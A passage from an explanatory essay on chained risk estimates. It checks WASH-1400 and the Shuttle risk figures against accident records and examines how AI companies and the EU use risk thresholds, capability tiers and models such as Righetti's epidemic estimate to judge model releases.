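The oldest chained estimates can now be checked against decades of experience. WASH-1400, a 1975 reactor study, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Wellock recounts that critics attacked its incomplete data, flawed calculations and limited peer review. The NRC asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study, and the panel published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

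According to the NRC's summary, the panel could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". Lewis made the same distinction in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, and said the panel had nevertheless commended the method. The NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

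Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an analysis from the nuclear industry's side, concluded that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high, but that its error bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article, compared the study's predictions with operating experience and cited an industry report's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly.

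Later accidents gave the industry's view little support. By 2012, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), the world's reactors had run for about 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years and had three to five core damage events. The count is three if the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 are one event, and five if each of the three damaged reactors counts separately. For comparison, the paper uses a frequency of one in 10,000 reactor-years, which it considers conservative for the most common type of reactor. The chance of seeing at least three events depends on the assumed rate:

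| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Events expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 8% to 19% |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 0.5 to 0.75 | 1.4% to 4% |
| 1 in 240,000 (WASH-1400 divided by 12) | 0.04 to 0.06 | Less than 0.005% |

The right count for this calculation is three, with Fukushima counted once, because the formula assumes independent events and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns there. The record is compatible with an estimate of one in 10,000 but fits one in 20,000 poorly. The last row is nearly impossible to reconcile with the record, if the industry's correction applies to core melts at all.

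This is a rough test of WASH-1400, because the report studied two American designs and did not claim to cover the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl. Three events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years is four to six times the rate it predicted. That is a respectable result for an estimate made before any such meltdown, and much closer than the officials' earlier figure of one in a million. The result also suggests that Lewis's panel was right to worry more about the width of the estimate's range than about its centre.

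### The Space Shuttle

Estimates for the Space Shuttle differed far more. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one Shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches.

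NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' had been. The engineers did not have much data either. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that there were no large statistical trials to draw on for Challenger, and that risk managers commonly have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments.

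Near the end of the programme, NASA re-estimated the risk of earlier flights using what it had since learned about the Shuttle's weaknesses. It put the chance of loss at around 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. So even the engineers may have been ten times too optimistic about the first flights. The flight record can't confirm this, because Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, and the chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights is about 20% whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

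Reactors and the Shuttle are famous partly because they had accidents, so these examples may make such estimates look less accurate than they usually are. An estimate for a disaster that never happened attracts less attention, even if it was far too high.

### The defence that designs changed

Defenders of risk analysis argue that engineers use it to find and fix weak points, so the later accident record comes from different machines than the ones analyzed. The general trend fits this argument. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that nuclear accidents causing more than $20 million of damage had become less frequent per reactor since the 1970s, and NASA's reconstruction shows the Shuttle becoming about nine times safer. But neither result shows that the analyses caused the improvement. Operators also learned from accidents, and NASA redesigned the joint that failed on Challenger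 only after the accident.

If engineers fix the problems an analysis reveals, there should be fewer accidents than it predicted. That defence works better for estimates that were too high. Reactors melted down more often than WASH-1400 implied, so its defenders have to argue that the accidents happened at plants it did not describe. That argument is reasonable for Chernobyl but harder to maintain for Three Mile Island, an American plant of one of the two general types in the study.

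The average can also fall while the worst case remains. The same 2015 analysis attributed nearly 60% of the total damage from 174 nuclear accidents to Fukushima. Its model gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, so ten years without one would be equally likely.

### When the argument itself is wrong

The managers' 1 in 100,000 went wrong in a way that no range around the number would have fixed, because the reasoning behind it was bad. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this kind of model error. A calculated risk is the probability of a catastrophe X if the argument for it is sound, so the full probability is

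P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given a flawed argument) × P(flawed)

Suppose a chain puts the yearly risk at 3 in 100 billion, as Fouchier's did for his laboratory. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000, the total is

(3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>

or about 1 in 10 million. This is more than 3,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Making the original calculation ten times more reassuring would leave the total unchanged.

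Ord and colleagues agree that an unknown flaw in a moderate estimate can just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But when the calculated risk is almost zero, practically any other value is higher. A flaw matters much less for a chain that gives 0.15% a year, and it could raise or lower the total. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the total is 0.32% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, and 0.12% if it is 0.01%.

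### Where the two new inputs come from

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to set a minimum for the chance of a flaw. A statistical study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is higher. Errors are common even in simple work where lives are at stake. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the times they give a drug.

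An argument with more steps has more chances for error. One safety analysis of a particle collider in New York used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. The collider had already run for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. The analysis relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. The researchers' corrected estimate was lower, below one in a trillion, so correcting a flaw does not always raise the estimated risk.

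Chained estimates of attacks and accidents probably have a much higher error rate than 1 in 1,000. The US government's bioterrorism assessment, Righetti's paper and Lipsitch and Inglesby's article all seem to contain mistakes, though at least two of these mistakes did not affect the main results. The calculation above counts only flaws that make the final number unusable. These are rarer than ordinary slips, but they include leaving out an important route.

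The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. One option is to use the best estimate that does not rely on the argument. For Fouchier's laboratory, that could be his critics' figure from accident reports, whose lower end was 1 in 10,000 a year. For the Shuttle, it could have been the failure rate of earlier rockets, which Feynman put at about 1 in 25. Even an analyst who thought the managers' reasoning was 90% likely to be sound would then have put the risk at about 1 in 250 per flight.

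Without such a fallback, the formula can support almost any conclusion. If the risk would be only one in a trillion even if the argument were flawed, the correction is negligible. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove it harmless. They answer that, where no plausible mechanism exists, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it. This answer works for pencils, but a dangerous virus has an obvious mechanism for causing disaster, and a new physics experiment falls somewhere in between.

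A second, independent argument can shrink the error term. If two arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But if half of the possible flaws are common to both, perhaps because they use the same data, that chance rises to about 1 in 200. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that one team try to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it.

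They also suggest checking whether the model correctly predicts smaller, more frequent events. Righetti's central values imply that about 2.6 people a year worldwide put at least a month of effort into a biological attack, nearly all of them without success. That is about 26 people in a decade, compared with about one under the much lower rate of intent in the appendix. Intelligence agencies that could detect most such attempts could distinguish the two rates within ten years, whereas counting the epidemics themselves would take centuries.

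## Using the number to decide about AI models

AI companies must decide whether to release a model long before anyone can check an estimate of the harm it might do. They can set a risk threshold in advance, which is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

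To use a threshold, an analyst calculates a chained estimate for the harm and period that the threshold covers. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company adds safeguards and the analyst recalculates.

The limit also depends on how many scenarios it covers. US regulators set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allows about the same total risk. If a regulator applied one overall limit separately to each of SaferAI's nine kinds of cyberattack, the total risk could be almost nine times what the regulator meant to allow.

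### One failure in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely to happen less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years, which assumes the aircraft never stops flying.

Manufacturers can't test this directly, because showing it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, but they can test the parts. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if three systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the product is one in a billion, and about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure would support each input. A shared cause that disabled all three systems once in a million hours would make the product 1,000 times too low, but such a cause would show up in a large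 fleet within a few years. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators based one of their limits on aviation because it had "good statistical data" and an "excellent safety record".

AI developers have no comparable record. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before some training runs continue. It acknowledged that such safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

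### A size of harm without a probability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions ..." in damage. Righetti's summary gives the dollar figure as $100 billion. The definition specifies how large the harm must be but not how probable, and a risk threshold needs both.

Every epidemic in Righetti's model would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, because the smallest kills 10,000 people. OpenAI therefore has to decide whether a 1% annual chance of one is too high, and its definition doesn't include a probability threshold. Righetti instead compares the definition with the expected harm of about $100 billion a year. This treats a 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster as equal to a certain loss of $100 billion, which is a reasonable way to compare risks but isn't part of OpenAI's definition. There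 is also no count of such epidemics to check the 1% against.

### Passing on the median and failing on the mean

Even with a complete threshold, the result can depend on which summary of the estimate the analyst compares with it. In Righetti's AI scenario, the median is 14,000 deaths a year, the mean of the fitted curve is about 79,000, and the 95th percentile is 305,000. With invented limits, the results are:

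| Limit, deaths per year | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 50,000 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 100,000 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 500,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If the limit is on expected deaths, the analyst should use the mean. A regulator who wants more certainty can require a high percentile to be below the limit. The regulator has to say so beforehand, because otherwise the company can choose whichever summary passes.

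Which number to use also depends on who has the burden of proof. Murray and colleagues say their method could support claims such as that a certain test score makes it 90% certain that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. On the curve fitted to Righetti's AI scenario, an analyst can be 90% sure that expected deaths are above about 2,200 a year, and 90% sure that they are below about 165,000. A regulator who must prove that a model is too dangerous would have to use the lower number, while a company that must prove its model is safe would have to use the higher one, which is 75 times as large.

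Sometimes the decision is the same whether a company uses the median or the mean. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a chance above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at one in a billion. Righetti estimates that AI would add about one percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic, with a range from 0.1 to 10. Even the low end of that range is ten times the British limit. These limits cover accidents in one industry and one country, so a limit for worldwide misuse might reasonably be looser. But a company that adopted the British limit would have to add safeguards whichever average it used.

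### Measuring the increase

Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the increase in risk that AI causes, since people already commit cybercrime and could already attempt biological attacks. The company must then choose what to measure the increase against. Suppose no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk compared with the models already available. Ten successive models could each add 0.09 points and pass, although together they would add 0.9, close to the whole increase in Righetti's scenario. Comparing every model with a world without AI would prevent this, but might penalise a company for risks that its competitors had already created. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies include their competitors' expected models in the comparison, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

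### What the rules ask for

The European Union comes closest to requiring a chained estimate. In July 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission's AI Office was due to begin enforcing those rules in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

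In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, companies agree to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. But the estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and one of the examples is "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", so a company can comply without giving a number. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* nevertheless describes this step as quantifying probability and severity. It also calls the step a major advance on current practice, which it may well be.

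The code also requires companies to define risk tiers by what a model can do. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. Companies must explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable and include a safety margin for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". WASH-1400's narrow error bounds and the forecasts of the laboratory trial would be good evidence for setting that margin, but the code does not specify how large it should be. Companies send their justification to the AI Office in a report, which could include probabilities that outsiders never see.

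In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, but again the definition gives a number only for the size of the harm, not its probability.

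The company says it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but it does this with tiers that describe capabilities. For instance, a model reaches the second biological and chemical tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. The tier's definition does not include how many novices would try, how many would succeed, or how likely an epidemic would be.

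OpenAI made its most prominent recent decision the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework* and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. To judge whether that overhead is worthwhile, OpenAI needs some idea of how much harm the monitoring prevents, even if it never writes down a probability.

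OpenAI's approach is common. Murray and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the leading companies' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities rather than for the risks themselves.

### From a risk limit to a test score

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would then test its model and compare the result with the capability threshold, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

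Righetti's model shows how this could work. Suppose a company allows an increase of 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of an epidemic. For every extra percentage point of science graduates who can make a virus, the chance rises by

20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 per million × 0.2 ≈ 0.03 percentage points

Ignoring its effects on other people and on intent, a model would therefore reach the limit when a trial showed that it helped about three more graduates in every hundred. That threshold would fall to about one in a hundred if the graduates' rate of intent were the survey's one in 10 million, and rise to 96 in a hundred if the rate were 30 times lower than Righetti assumed.

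The company has thus moved the uncertainty from the release decision to the choice of threshold. This is still useful, because the company has to settle on a threshold before it knows how its model performs. But it also needs a test that can detect an effect of three percentage points. The 2025 laboratory trial had a confidence interval about 17 points wide, so a trial of that size could not do this reliably.

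### The case for and against numbers

SaferAI's researchers argue that numbers let people compare AI risks with one another and with better-understood risks in other industries, and see where experts disagree. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They don't want regulators to rely on probabilities alone. All five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and finance, also have fixed safety requirements for unacceptable events.

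Koessler and colleagues add that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest, among other remedies, asking different assessors about different steps, so that nobody judges the total. This helps only if the assessors are independent of the company. If five assessors each lower their answer by a fifth, which is hard to notice in this kind of judgement, the product falls by two-thirds.

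The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no suitable reference class or well-tested theory to calculate from, only subjective judgement. They prefer policies that make sense over a wide range of estimates, like the robust choice against attackers.

Their objection is strong for extinction and for some inputs to narrower models, such as the number of people who would attempt a biological attack. It is weaker for ransomware, where analysts can compare an estimate with records of attacks. A company that leaves out the numbers still has to make a judgement, because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, releasing a model means accepting some level of risk.

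They conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, if an estimate is above the limit, the company could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This suits estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten, because a false alarm would lead to some extra testing but wouldn't stop the release. But an estimate below the limit should not count as proof that the model is safe.

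### Orders of magnitude

Another option is to claim less precision. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) place risks on a ten-level scale using bands that each span orders of magnitude. They estimate likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm.

Reporting a band instead of a single number avoids implying that the difference between 0.15% and 0.2% is meaningful, but it exaggerates differences near the edges of bands. If one band runs from 0.1% to 1% and the next from 1% to 10%, Righetti's central estimate moves up a band in the AI scenario, from 0.15% to 1.05%, while his reviewers' median rises sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%, and stays in the same band. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario, 0.15% to about 13%, covers parts of three bands, so an analyst who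 reports only one still claims too much precision.

### Using the model to decide what to measure

Analysts can also use a chain without relying on its final number. Murray and colleagues suggest using it to find the steps that most limit attackers and the measurements that would reduce uncertainty most. They describe how Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied AI-assisted cyberattacks by looking for steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources and then estimating how much AI reduces the resources those steps need.

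In Righetti's model, intent is the input to investigate first. Varying it across its plausible values changes the result by a factor of hundreds, while varying escalation from 10% to 40% changes it by a factor of four. But better information about intent is worth getting only if it could change a decision. It might not under the British limit of one in 10,000 a year, because AI would add about three in 10,000 even if intent were 30 times lower.

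Assessing one step at a time can also understate the danger. Righetti finds that expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

### Is a sevenfold rise easier to defend?

An analyst who distrusts the absolute numbers may prefer to say only that AI would make an epidemic seven times as likely. A factor cancels out of this ratio if AI doesn't change it and it is the same for every group of attackers. For instance, halving the chance of escalation halves the risk both with and without AI.

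Other factors cancel only partly. Here are the results of Righetti's model, multiplied by hand, for four sets of intent values, assuming each time that AI doubles intent among people without a PhD:

| Intent without AI | Risk per year without AI | Risk per year with AI | Increase, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's values | 0.15% | 1.13% | 1.0 | 7 |
| All 30 times lower | 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.03 | 7 |
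| Survey's central answers | 4.1% | 12.2% | 8.1 | 3 |
| 0.03 per million for everyone | 0.06% | 1.3% | 1.3 | 23 |

The increase varies by a factor of about 250 and the ratio by a factor of about eight, so the ratio is much more stable here. That stability doesn't come from errors in intent canceling out, which happens only when every group's intent is wrong by the same factor. The survey's answers raise biologists' intent far more than other people's, which lowers the ratio.

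The ratio also depends on what AI is assumed to change. Righetti assumes that people without a PhD would be as good at avoiding the police and other practical obstacles with AI as without it. If AI brought in less capable people, and this halved the chance of success at this stage, the sevenfold rise would become about fourfold. If AI doubled that chance instead, the rise would be thirteenfold. The six expert reviewers' medians implied only a threefold rise.

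A ratio cannot show whether a model is within a risk limit. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the table, a sevenfold rise adds one percentage point a year in the first row and 0.03 points in the second, so a limit of 0.1 points would rule out the first model and allow the second. For a danger that did not exist before AI, such as a system escaping its developers' control, there is no earlier risk to divide by.

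Ratios are more useful than absolute estimates for choosing between safeguards. If one safeguard blocks 90% of the extra attacks and another blocks 50% at the same cost, the first is better whether AI adds 0.03 or 8 percentage points to the annual risk. A company still needs an absolute estimate to decide how much to spend on that safeguard.
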